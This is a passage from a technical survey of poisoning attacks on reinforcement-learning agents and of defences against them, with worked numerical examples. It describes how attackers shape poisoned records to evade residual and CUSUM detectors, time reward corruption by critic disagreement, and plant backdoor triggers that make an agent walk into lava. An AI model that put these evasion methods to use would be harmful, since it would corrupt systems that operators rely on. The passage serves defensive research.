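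The agent's own progress changes the data too. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) proposes a defence for an agent that controls a radio network. The defence clips each reward to a fixed range, then discards it if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the running average of accepted rewards. The average starts from a warm-up period that the operator assumes is clean. The defence is designed for an attacker who reverses the sign of the reward, or shrinks it, whenever the agent does well.

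Suppose the warm-up rewards average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the filter accepts anything within three standard deviations of the average, from −0.1 to 0.5. If an attacker changes a reward of 0.2 to −0.2, the filter catches it, but if the attacker halves it to 0.1, the filter does not. The filter can also discard genuine records. It would accept rewards that improve gradually, but if the agent suddenly discovers an action worth 1.0, the filter discards every record of it. Because the average includes only accepted rewards, these records never raise it, and the agent never learns that the action is good.

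Updating the reference model solves that problem but creates another, because a model that learns from poisoned logs can lead the filter to accept more poisoned records. In the earlier example, action A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.6. The filter accepts any reward within 0.2 of the reference model's estimate for A, and each accepted record moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the new reward. An attacker who always reports 0.2 less than the current estimate lowers it by 0.02 each time. If no true records of A arrive in between, 21 false ones lower the estimate from 1.0 to 0.58, below the value of B, and the filter rejects none of them.

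With a frozen reference model, the filter would never accept a reward below 0.8 for A, so A would stay ahead. But if readers really lost interest in A and its reward fell to 0.5, the filter would reject every true record of the change.

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) showed in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* that an attacker can shift what a real anomaly detector treats as normal. In an earlier test of the same kind of F-Secure system, with data from 247 computers, false entries from one computer made the system treat a suspicious program launch as ordinary after a single update. Smaller shifts were hard to tell from natural change. Comparing the computers with one another did not help, because honest computers differed so much. Comparing each computer with its own past was more promising, although it can miss small changes and attackers who were present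 from the start.

The threshold for an outlier detector is also hard to set. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an attacker who learns how the defence behaves and adjusts to it. The paper proves that a defence that ignores the structure of the attack can fall behind the best possible setting by an amount that grows in proportion to time. It adds that knowing the right threshold is usually a strong assumption, and a stronger one when the attacker keeps changing strategy.

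### Poison shaped to look like ordinary error

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng tested these detectors against an attacker who tries to evade them. The victim plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. The model had learned from a million clean transitions before the victim fine-tuned it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could replace the next state in up to 500 (10%) of the new transitions but could not change the starting states, actions or rewards.

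The attack first finds a slightly wrong world model that would lead the agent to make bad plans. It then picks false next states that push ordinary training towards that model. To make these states harder to detect, a penalty keeps their residuals close to the reference model's normal error. The attacker chooses the penalty's weight.

The table shows average returns over ten runs. In the third column, the attacker used the same method but aimed at a randomly distorted model.

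| Task | No attack | Random target | Chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Robot arm playing soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

The attack reduced the agent's return by 8% to 25% on these tasks. These losses are much smaller than the collapses in some earlier experiments, but the poisoned records were chosen to look normal. Choosing the target carefully did not always strengthen the attack, since the random target did more harm in the pushing task.

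The average residual stayed at 0.090 for the walking humanoid and rose only from 0.051 to 0.052 for the running dog. However, these averages cover the whole dataset, and nine tenths of it was clean. For the running cheetah, the average rose from 0.028 to 0.034. If the altered tenth accounts for all of that rise, its residuals went up by about 0.06, to roughly three times the normal level, and a check on single records might have detected them.

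Hu and colleagues ran CUSUM on two of the tasks, setting the threshold so that about 5% of clean trajectories (recorded runs) would raise a false alarm. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Weight on disguise | AUC | Poisoned trajectories caught | False alarms |
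|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

CUSUM was useful against the crude pushing attack but nearly useless once the attacker gave disguise half the weight. The samples were small, though. The pushing test compared 50 poisoned trajectories with 50 clean ones, so 8% against 6% means four alarms against three. The walking test had only ten of each. Scattering the false records may also have helped the attacker, because only about one record in ten was false and CUSUM works best when false records come in a row.

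In a separate test on the walking humanoid, trimming made the attack more damaging. The attack reduced the return to 521 without trimming, and to 183 when the learner dropped the worst-fitting 20% of records. Scores varied widely between test episodes, with standard deviations above 300, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poison caused the filter to remove clean records. For example, suppose 500 of 5,000 records are false and the learner drops 20%, or 1,000 records. If the false records fit as well as the true ones, about 100 of them are dropped and 400 remain among 4,000, so the poisoning rate is still 10%. If they fit better than the true ones, all 500 remain and the rate rises to 12.5%. Trimming may also do damage by removing rare but useful experience, which could be tested by trimming clean data.

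Adding clean data helped somewhat. With the number of false records fixed at 500, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 records raised the return from 521 to 679, still well below the 866 achieved without poisoning in that series of tests.

Two other checks look more promising than the residual. The first compares the next state logged in each record with the starting state of the following record, which should be the same observation. This would expose the main attack, which changes only the first copy. Hu and colleagues therefore built a version that changes both. With 5% of the records altered, it reduced the walking humanoid's return to 784, so the check makes the attack harder but does not stop it.

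The other check tests the updated world model on fresh transitions. In the pushing task, the poisoned model's prediction error was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model, even though the poisoned data had looked normal. Hu and colleagues consider this a late defence, because the agent may do harm before anyone notices. Trying out each update in a safe setting first would reduce that risk. However, the attack does not always raise the error much, and for a walking dog the increase was only from 0.056 to 0.061.

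These tests gave the attacker several advantages. It knew the world model's design, starting parameters and training loss, and it could collect clean data from a copy of the environment. It also edited the model's internal (latent) encoding of each observation instead of the sensor readings. A real attacker would usually have to find readings that produce the desired encoding, and there is only preliminary evidence that such poison works against a victim with a different encoder. Also, nobody had adapted the detectors to this attack. The results show that standard residual checks are not enough against a well-informed attacker, but better detectors may exist.

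### A thousand false records in a million

Even the better CUSUM result would be hard to use on a large log. Suppose a log holds a million records, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 40% of the poison with 6% false alarms. (The percentages in the pushing test were for whole trajectories, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 400 | 600 |
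| Clean | 59,940 | 939,060 |

The detector flags 60,340 records, of which 400, or about one in 150, are poisoned. At a minute each, checking them by hand would take about 1,000 hours. Deleting them would remove 6% of the clean data and lower the poisoning rate only from 0.1% to 0.064%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04%.

The alarms are still of some use to an operator who can check only a fixed number of records. Flagged records are more than six times as likely to be poisoned as the average record, so checking them first will find over six times as much poison as checking records at random.

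Grouping alarms by source helps more. An honest account with 100 records would have about six flagged, while an account with 100 false records would have about 40, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even a weak detector can pick out a dishonest account this way if signatures reliably link each record to its source and the attacker has not spread the poison over many accounts. It may also pick out honest accounts whose behaviour is unusual.

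### Detectors that worked

F-Secure's most successful detector judged sources this way. It summarised each computer's submission in 18 numbers, learned only from honest submissions how those numbers normally vary, and flagged submissions outside the usual range. Patel reports that it caught all 1,000 poisoned submissions in tests of two attacks. About 85% of its alarms were correct for one attack and over 99.5% for the other.

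The first of those figures is high in large part because so many submissions were poisoned. With 1,000 poisoned submissions, having 85% of alarms correct means about 176 were false. If only five submissions had been poisoned and the number of false alarms had stayed the same, about 3% of the alarms would have been correct.

F-Secure then ran the detector on live data for three months, with no known attacks. Of more than 40,000 submissions a day, it flagged between 20 and 80. The company investigated 20 computers that had repeatedly triggered it. Most were legitimate but unusual, such as servers running maintenance tasks or machines with rare software. One was malfunctioning, and three were running malicious programs for analysis or security testing, so excluding those four was right.

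This false-alarm rate is very low, and the detector did not need retraining in that time. But the live version used a much stricter definition of "unusual" than the version that caught every attack, and Patel gives no detection rate for the live version. The designers had also studied the attacks before choosing the 18 numbers, so a new kind of attack could be harder to catch.

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tested two defences on handwritten-digit classifiers that learn continuously. One rejects a new example if the current classifier gives its label a probability below 10%. Without this rule, an attack with 10% poisoned data raised the rate of confusion between 6s and 9s from 12% to 25%. With the rule, the attack had no effect, and the rule did no harm when there was no attack.

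The rule needs a classifier that is already fairly stable, because an untrained one would reject good examples. A high threshold also slows adaptation when the data really do change. Collinge and colleagues expect attackers to respond with subtler and more persistent poisoning.

The paper's other defence runs a fast learner and a slow one side by side and blends their answers, using 200 clean examples to set the weights. Before the attack, the fast learner had 92% of the weight. Its share gradually fell to 8% as the attack made it less accurate, then rose again once it had recovered. The slow learner limited the damage without the defence having to identify any poisoned examples.

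The example with actions A and B shows both the benefit and the drawback of this idea. With a step size of 0.1, one forged reward of −4 halved the estimate for A. With a step size of 0.001, the same reward would lower the estimate only from 1.0 to 0.995. If rewards are clipped, it takes 511 forged zeros in a row to make the slow learner prefer B, compared with five for the fast one. But if A really became worthless, the slow learner would need just as many true records before it switched to B.

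In reinforcement learning, the clean examples would have to show which learner makes better decisions, and the two learners would share a log that the poisoned policy had helped produce. Collinge and colleagues did not test either problem because their classifiers had no influence on the data they received.

### Signs inside the network

A backdoor signal can be made of ordinary parts. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested an existing defence that removes anything from the agent's view that does not occur in clean data. In the Atari game Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner of the screen, but not a signal consisting of one missing brick. Missing bricks are common in the game, although this one could not go missing in normal play. The defence also took several days to run, longer than it took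 to train the agent.

They then looked for the signal in the agent's own network. The agent had to cross a small grid without touching lava, and its backdoor made it walk into the lava when the lava squares formed a cross. Without the cross, it reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, the same as a clean agent. But many of the network's neurons were more active when the cross was in view than when the goal was.

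The detector needs no examples of the signal. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and calculates each neuron's usual range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. If too many values in a new episode fall outside these ranges, it flags the episode. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with the cross and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. An operator could respond to an alarm by handing control to a person.

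Vyas and colleagues tried nine versions of the detector, and all separated the two kinds of episode well, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.98. But the figures of 92% and 3% come from the best of 80 alarm thresholds. A defender who has never seen the signal would have to choose a threshold without knowing which works best, and might get a worse result. Vyas acknowledges in the later thesis that the tests covered only one environment and that the method requires full access to the network.

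A 3% false-alarm rate means 300 unnecessary handovers in 10,000 normal episodes. If the agent keeps learning, each update can change its neurons' normal activity, so the operator would have to measure the ranges again in episodes known to be clean. The detector also catches a backdoor only when somebody uses it, so it does not show which records created the backdoor.

Other detectors learn from agents already known to be clean or backdoored. The US research programme TrojAI supplied 300 such agents for this purpose. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that changing the rewards in the training environment was often sufficient to produce a backdoored agent. Vyas and colleagues argue that most users lack the resources to train so many agents for their own task.

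### Testing the source of the rewards

An operator can test for poisoning before a suspicious record arrives. *Bait* (2026) describes a test for companies that train language-model agents with rewards from a customer's system. The company mixes a few openly harmful answers, written by a separate model, with the agent's own answers and has the customer's system score them all. If the harmful answers earn higher rewards, the system is rewarding harm, and the company penalises the agent for learning from it.

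A source can be tested with items whose correct score is already known. This needs no model of normal data, and poisoned scores cannot escape detection by resembling ordinary error. However, the source must be willing to score whatever it receives. A news site cannot make its readers click on a chosen article, but a chatbot's operator could occasionally show users two answers, one of them plainly wrong. Anyone who votes at random or always for the worse answer would soon stand out, but someone who votes honestly on everything except one company's products would pass.

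## What can disagreement among an ensemble reveal?

A residual measures how far a record is from one model's prediction. An operator can also train several models, called an *ensemble*, for the same task and compare their predictions. *Ensemble disagreement* is the spread of those predictions, measured, for example, by their standard deviation.

The members of an ensemble differ partly because each network starts from its own random weights. Training makes their predictions similar where the log holds many records, but where it holds none, each member's predictions still partly reflect its starting weights. Developers often also train each member on its own *bootstrap sample*, drawn at random from the log with replacement. Each sample repeats some records and omits about a third, so only some members learn a conclusion that rests on one or two records.

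High disagreement is mainly a sign of too little data. A learner can use it to flag a record, to give the record less weight in the update, or to act on a cautious estimate near the low end of the ensemble members' predictions. Only flagging is meant to identify bad records, while the other two limit the effect of any uncertain record, whether it is true or false.

### One forged record, then twenty

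Suppose the true value of action A is 1.0, and five ensemble members estimate it from a log of ten true records. An attacker adds one forged record with a reward of −4. Each member draws 11 records with replacement from the 11 now in the log. The forged record appears twice in one member's sample, once in two others and not at all in the remaining two.

The same attacker also targets a new action, D, whose true value is 1.5. D has no records yet, so the members have only their starting guesses about it. The attacker forges 20 records in which D earns 0.

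| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, after one forged record | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| D, before the attack | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| D, after 20 forged records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single forged record makes the members disagree about A, but the 20 forged records make them agree about D, because every sample contains some of those records and nothing that contradicts them. A detector that flags high disagreement would have flagged D before the attack but not after it.

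The members disagree because each averaged a different bootstrap sample of the log. If all five had averaged the full log, each would have estimated A at 0.55, and their disagreement would have stayed at zero.

A cautious estimate protects against forged records that make a bad action look good, but it adds to the harm from those that make a good action look bad. Suppose action B has a settled value of 0.6, and the five estimates for A average 0.64 after one forged record. A learner that uses the average stays with A, but one that uses the second-lowest estimate, 0.55, switches to B. If the attacker had instead forged a reward of 7 for B, with ten true records and the same draws, B's average would have risen to 1.07 and overtaken A, while its second-lowest estimate would have stayed at 0.6.

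### Less weight for uncertain records

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, worked out how much a learner gains by giving uncertain records less weight. In their problem each episode is a single choice, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the chosen action's features *x*. The learner estimates the weights θ by minimising

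λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ wᵢ (θ · xᵢ − rᵢ)², where wᵢ = min(1, α/uᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the recorded reward, and λ is a constant that keeps θ near zero while there is little data. uᵢ is how uncertain the learner was about the action when choosing it, and any record with uᵢ above α loses weight. He, Zhou and colleagues calculate uᵢ with a formula instead of an ensemble, but the formula and an ensemble's disagreement both measure how loosely the earlier records determine the prediction.

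If every action has its own feature, uᵢ = 1/√(λ + W), where W is the total weight of that action's earlier records. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first record of an action has an uncertainty of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.1. If its reward is falsely logged as 1 when the true reward is 0, the estimate rises to 0.09, compared with 0.5 without the weighting. The weight reaches 1 after about 180 records, and by then a single false record moves the estimate by only 0.01, with or without the weighting.

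The same argument works in general. A record falsified by an amount cᵢ can shift the estimate by at most wᵢuᵢ|cᵢ|, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. The weight is defined to keep wᵢuᵢ at or below α, so the total shift is at most αC, where C is the total amount of falsification across all records. If α is roughly √d/C, for *d* features, this shift is no larger than the error from ordinary noise.

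The weight depends on the action and the earlier choices, but not on the recorded reward. True and false records logged for the same action at the same moment get the same weight, so the method cannot detect the false ones. It also slows learning, since the learner in the example needs about 180 records to become as certain as an unweighted learner is after 99. But the delay helps against the forged records of D. After 20 of them, the weighted learner's uncertainty about D is still 0.5, compared with 0.22 without weights. Because this kind of learner adds a bonus to uncertain actions, it will try D sooner and observe its true reward.

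With the right α, regret over T rounds is on the order of d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms. Earlier work showed that no learner can do better. One older method had a bound of d√T + dC√T. With ten features (d = 10), a million rounds and an attack size of C = 1,000, the new bound is 20,000 and the old one is about ten million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner could lose at most one million, which is less than the old bound.

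An operator rarely knows C, the total corruption, and has to guess it. If the true total is below the guess, the bound holds with the guess in place of C. If it is above, the learner may lose reward in every round. A guess of √T leaves the order of the regret unchanged and covers a total corruption of 1,000 in a million rounds, or an average of 0.001 per round. He, Zhou and colleagues also prove that a learner whose regret is close to the best possible on clean data cannot be safe once C reaches about √T. The attacks of Rangi and colleagues described earlier need about that much corruption. A learner can tolerate more corruption, but only by accepting higher regret when nobody is attacking.

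### From weighted sums to neural networks

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extended the method to learners that are not weighted sums. The learner divides each record's squared error by

σₜ² = max(1, (1/α) · max |f(zₜ) − f̂(zₜ)| / √(λ + Σₛ (f(zₛ) − f̂(zₛ))²/σₛ²))

where zₜ is the new state and action, the sum runs over earlier records, f̂ is the learner's best fit, and the maximum is over all other functions *f* that remain plausible. The top of the fraction is the disagreement between *f* and f̂ about the new record, and the bottom is their disagreement about the old ones. If two functions can differ on the new record only by also differing on the old ones, the fraction is small and the record keeps its full weight. An ensemble is a practical substitute for this search, because it compares a handful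 of functions instead of all of them.

The regret still grows like √T + C when the environment has several steps and the records can contain false next states as well as false rewards. Both terms also grow with the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly how many records in a row can each be unpredictable from the ones before. For a very flexible network, this number could be large enough to make the bound useless.

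In an offline log, each record's weight depends on all the others. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, start with equal weights and recalculate them until none changes by more than a factor of two. For an environment with *d* features and a log of *n* episodes with total corruption *C*, the loss due to corruption is of the order *dC/n*. An earlier bound for a similar setting was *d*√(*C/n*). With ten features and an average corruption of 0.01 per episode, the new bound is 0.1 and the old one is 1, which is the most an episode can earn in this setting. The result assumes that the operator knows *C* and that the log covers the situations a good policy would meet.

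Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, apply the idea to agents that learn a model of the environment. They measure uncertainty by how far two plausible models can differ in the probabilities they give to the next states. Online, the regret is again of the order √T + C, and offline, the loss from corruption is of the order C/n. They also prove that no method can avoid the online bound's linear growth with C. The attacker is weaker than many in earlier sections. It can change how often each next state occurs but cannot produce one that is impossible in the true environment, and the agent knows the true rewards.

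### How much an ensemble adds in practice

Yang and colleagues' robust version of implicit Q-learning, an offline method, uses disagreement to form a cautious estimate. It trains three or five Q-functions and takes a low quantile of their estimates, such as the 10th or 25th percentile. When the Q-functions disagree about a record, this lowers its estimated value, so the policy copies its action less. In the researchers' measurements, corrupted records lost more value this way than clean ones.

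The new learner also rescales the observations and replaces the squared error with the *Huber loss*, which grows linearly for large errors and so limits the influence of extreme targets. The table gives average scores on three robot tasks with 30% of records corrupted in one field at a time. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. In the last column, the researchers either used a separately trained agent to choose damaging false values or reversed the sign of the reward.

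| Learner | Use of an ensemble | Random corruption | Chosen corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | Caution about unfamiliar actions | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| MSG | Caution about unfamiliar actions | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| MSG with uncertainty weighting | The same, with less weight on uncertain records | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | The lower of two estimates | 43.6 | 33.1 |
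| Robust implicit Q-learning | A low quantile of three or five estimates | 60.0 | 56.2 |

An ensemble alone gave no protection. The ensemble methods EDAC and MSG learn well from clean data, but corruption cut their performance by more than 60%, and they were very sensitive even when 10% of records were corrupted. The fourth row shows the practical version of Ye, Yang and colleagues' method, which doubled MSG's score under random corruption but did no better than behaviour cloning under chosen corruption. Yang and colleagues suspect its uncertainty estimates are still unstable.

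The quantile estimate probably accounts for a minority of the robust learner's gain. When the researchers corrupted all four fields and removed one component at a time, removing the Huber loss did the most harm. The quantile estimate helped mainly against false observations and actions, and the Huber loss against false rewards and next states. Judging from the individual scores under random corruption, false rewards and next states account for 77% of the improvement over ordinary implicit Q-learning.

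Caution can even be harmful when next states are false. Taking the lower of two estimates worked better than using a single Q-function against most kinds of corruption, but with false next states it made the estimates diverge towards large negative values. On Hopper with false next states, the robust learner raised the score from 1.3 to 51.5 under random corruption and from 1.3 to 65.7 under chosen corruption. In both cases it used the 50th percentile, or median, which involves no caution.

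Yang and colleagues also chose the quantile, the number of Q-functions and the Huber setting separately for each task and each corrupted field. An operator who does not know which field an attacker has changed could not do this, so the scores in the last row are somewhat optimistic. Their tests with every field corrupted at once are closer to what an operator would face, and the robust learner still scored highest in those.

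Later work has built on this learner without relying more on disagreement. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adds a training method that looks for parameters whose error stays low when they change slightly. On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted observations, this raised the score from 26.0 to 33.7, but with batches of eight records or fewer it scored below the original learner. He and colleagues (2025) start from the same robust learner in their method for agents that move from offline to online learning. Their main tests corrupt 30% of the offline data and 50% of the online data, but only with random noise.

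### Disagreement as a detector

Studies that test whether disagreement can detect poisoned training records are hard to find. One of the closest is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), who compared 15 detectors of faults in running agents. They trained the detectors on clean episodes in six environments. Then they introduced faults such as sensor noise, lost readings and a stuck motor, and compared each faulty step with the same step of a matching clean run.

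| Detector | AUC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Residual of a single model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 steps |
| Ensemble's prediction error | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 steps |
| The new method, averaged over 20 steps | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |

Disagreement did worse than the residual of one model. A likely reason is that it does not use the recorded next state. The score is the spread of the members' predictions of what should follow from a state and action. If an attacker changes only the next state or the reward, an ensemble trained on clean data gives the false record the same score as the true one. Disagreement can show only that the state and action are unfamiliar. The third detector in the table does compare its predictions with the recorded next state, and it was only slightly better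 than the single model.

The new method predicts transitions both forwards and backwards. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version that only predicts forwards, which separated faulty steps from normal ones about as well and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Much of the advantage came from averaging over 20 steps. Like CUSUM, this averaging helps less when false records are scattered.

These faults were also not designed to escape detection, and the detectors were trained on clean data. In the earlier example of 1,000 poisoned records in a million, the disagreement detector would correctly flag 950 records and raise about 345,000 false alarms. It could do worse on poisoned logs. It could also do better if the ensemble members train on the log itself and only some of them receive the forged records, as in the example with action A.

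*DT²* (2026) includes a detector of unknown situations that sets its alarm threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement among four dynamics models on the training records. Any poisoned training records that make the models disagree also raise the threshold.

*BCPPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, examined the related question of whether disagreement follows actual error. It compared the spread of several cost estimates with what happened in 223,607 transitions from 15 trained policies. Disagreement gave some warning that the agent was about to hit a boundary, but only seven policies had the mix of hits and misses needed for that test. The paper concludes that its results rule out the stronger claim that disagreement tracks true error or risk.

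### An attacker can read the same signal

In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) used disagreement to time an attack. They attacked a soft actor-critic agent that sets a radio transmitter's power and adjusts a reflecting panel to maximize the data rate. This kind of agent has two *critics*, networks that each estimate the Q-value of the chosen action, and it normally learns from the lower estimate.

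At each step, the attacker compares the gap between the two critics' outputs with the last 200 gaps. If the current gap is in the top quarter, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability *p*. This corrupts about 12.5% of rewards when *p* is 0.5, and at most about 25%, when *p* is 1. The attacker changes no observations or actions and needs no knowledge of the environment, but it has to see both critics' outputs.

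The attack lowered the data rate more than an attack that altered every second reward, which was about four times as many rewards as this one altered. It was also more effective than an attack aimed at moments when the agent was exploring, which weakened as exploration declined. Larger reflecting panels normally give a higher data rate, and the attack removed much of that benefit. Each comparison used ten training runs.

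The size of the losses is uncertain because Tashman and Cherkaoui show them only as curves. They describe one graph as showing the data rate but label it as reward, so the plotted loss may include the amounts the attacker subtracted. With a subtraction of 1.5 and a poisoning rate of 12.5%, those amounts would average about 0.19 per step. The rival attack also used changes of varying size, so a comparison with equal changes at the same number of random moments would show more clearly how much the timing contributes. Earlier work by Sun and colleagues on choosing which batches to poison makes a real effect of timing plausible.

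The critics disagree widely where the agent is still learning an action's value, so a false reward there can change its estimate, and a true reward is especially useful. With *p* at 0.5, about half of the high-disagreement records are poisoned. Deleting every high-disagreement record would remove the poison along with a quarter of the agent's experience, including the records most useful for learning.

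Uncertainty weighting looks like a better response because this attacker targets the records that would get the lowest weights. The attacker could switch to records with less disagreement but would probably need to poison more of them. Tashman and Cherkaoui tested neither this defence nor any detector, although they describe the attack as hard to detect.

An operator who can verify some rewards could also use the gap to choose which ones to check. In this attack, about half the records in the top quarter are false, compared with one in eight overall, so checks there would find four times as much poison as random checks. The operator would have to save the gap when the agent logs the record, because later training changes it. Keeping the critics' outputs private would also help, though an attacker who sees the training data might be able to train copies of the critics.

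### Separate data for each member

The 20 forged records of D gave all five members the same wrong estimate because all five drew their training data from the same log. An operator could instead divide the accounts that supply the data into five groups and train one member on each. If the forged records came from accounts in the first group, only member 1's estimate for D would move to 0. The others would keep their initial estimates, and the standard deviation would be 0.25 instead of 0. The operator would still see that D's value is uncertain. Some of the proofs in the next section depend on splitting data this way.

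However, each member learns from only a fifth of the data. Random error in an average grows with the square root of that reduction, so it would be about 2.2 times as large. Members may also disagree because their groups of readers have different tastes. An attacker with accounts in every group can still mislead every member.

Online ensembles, by contrast, usually share all their data. In a common design, one member chooses all the actions in an episode, and every member learns from the same replay buffer. This design can help an agent recover from poisoning. After the single forged record of A, members 1 and 5 still rank A above B, so the ensemble would keep choosing A in about two episodes out of five and logging its true reward, whereas a single agent that had switched to B might never return to A.

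Sharing data can also make individual members of an ensemble perform worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten agents, each of which generated a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. Individual members did worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four robot tasks. Letting the members vote, or averaging their actions, often but not always made up for the loss.

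To find out why individual ensemble members performed poorly, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches from one buffer. One agent had generated 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second did much worse, so the problem was learning mainly from data that other policies had collected. A larger buffer helped in some robot tasks but mostly not in Atari. Using fewer members, or having them share parts of their networks, improved the individual members but reduced the benefit of voting. Those changes would also make disagreement less informative to a defender.

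Lin and colleagues got better results when each member also learned to predict the other members' value estimates. This improved the individual members and kept the benefit of combining them. But the experiments included no poisoned data, and the extra task could give a poisoned member a new way to influence the others.

Fully separate members would not learn from one another's experience, but in an ensemble of ten, each would have only a tenth of the data. An operator might largely avoid this problem by training the deployed agent on the whole log and using the separate models only to choose which records to verify. Those models would need enough data to show when a conclusion depends on a single group of accounts, but not enough to act well.

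## Can a learner be guaranteed to withstand a given amount of corruption?

Training each member of an ensemble on separate data also allows *certified robustness*, a proof that the outcome stays within stated limits if no more than a stated amount of data is corrupted.

Proven guarantees against corruption take two forms. A regret bound limits the total reward a learner loses while it learns, and the limit rises with the amount of corruption. A certificate for a policy trained on a fixed log gives a number of false records that the log can contain without changing the policy's action in a particular state, or without pushing its return below a certain figure.

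### A loss that grows with the corruption

Some loss in proportion to the corruption is unavoidable. Suppose action A earns 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while B earns 0.6 in both. In the first environment, an attacker reports 0.2 for A during the first C episodes, so the records from the two environments are identical for those episodes. A learner that does well on clean data soon settles on B in the second environment. It therefore also settles on B in the first, where it loses 0.4 per episode for nearly all of the C episodes.

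Ordinary learners can lose far more than this minimum. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) point out that standard methods do most of their exploring early, so corrupting only the first episodes can damage them permanently. Their learner runs several copies of a standard method side by side. Copy ℓ adds each episode to its data with probability about 1/2^ℓ, so if 1,000 episodes are corrupted, the tenth copy receives about one of them.

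The copies that keep few episodes learn slowly, but poison rarely misleads them. Each copy passes the actions that could still be the best to the next faster copy, which chooses only among them. The learner sometimes switches to a slower copy mid-episode, so that the slower copies also gain experience of the states the faster ones reach. The operator does not need to know how many episodes are corrupted.

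Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

C H³ √(SKT) + H⁶ K (S²C + SC²)

for S states, K actions, episodes of H steps, T steps in total and C corrupted episodes. Take an environment with 20 states, five actions and ten steps per episode, and let 100 episodes be corrupted. The first term is then 1,000,000 × √T and the second is 1.2 trillion. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner cannot lose more than T in any case. The bound falls below T only after about three trillion steps. Lykouris and colleagues did not try to reduce the powers of H, so this figure reflects the proof more than the learner's likely behaviour.

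Later work improved how the bound depends on C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives a bound that adds the corruption to the √T term instead of multiplying the two. Its learner treats each whole policy as one option. It tries policies that look bad less often but never rules them out, so a policy that looks bad because of early poison can recover. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieves √T + C, the best possible order, for an unknown C. Uncertainty weighting has a similar bound, but the operator has to guess C.

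The table compares the three bounds over a million episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1. It counts each corrupted episode as one unit of corruption and omits factors that depend on the size of the environment.

| Corruption C | Lykouris and colleagues: C√T + C² | Chen and colleagues: √T + C² | Wei and colleagues: √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
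| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000,000 | 100,001,000 | 11,000 |

Any figure above a million is useless, because the learner cannot lose more than that. The last column stays below this limit even when 1% of episodes are corrupted, but its figure of 11,000 would rise to 1.1 million if the size of the environment added a factor of 100.

The better bounds can take a lot of computation to achieve. In the environment above, the learner of Chen and colleagues might have to consider about 10¹⁴⁰ policies. For linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Wei and colleagues have two algorithms. One reaches √T + C but is impractical to run. The other is efficient but has a bound of √((1 + C)T). With C at 1,000, the efficient algorithm's bound is about 31,600, compared with 2,000 for the impractical one.

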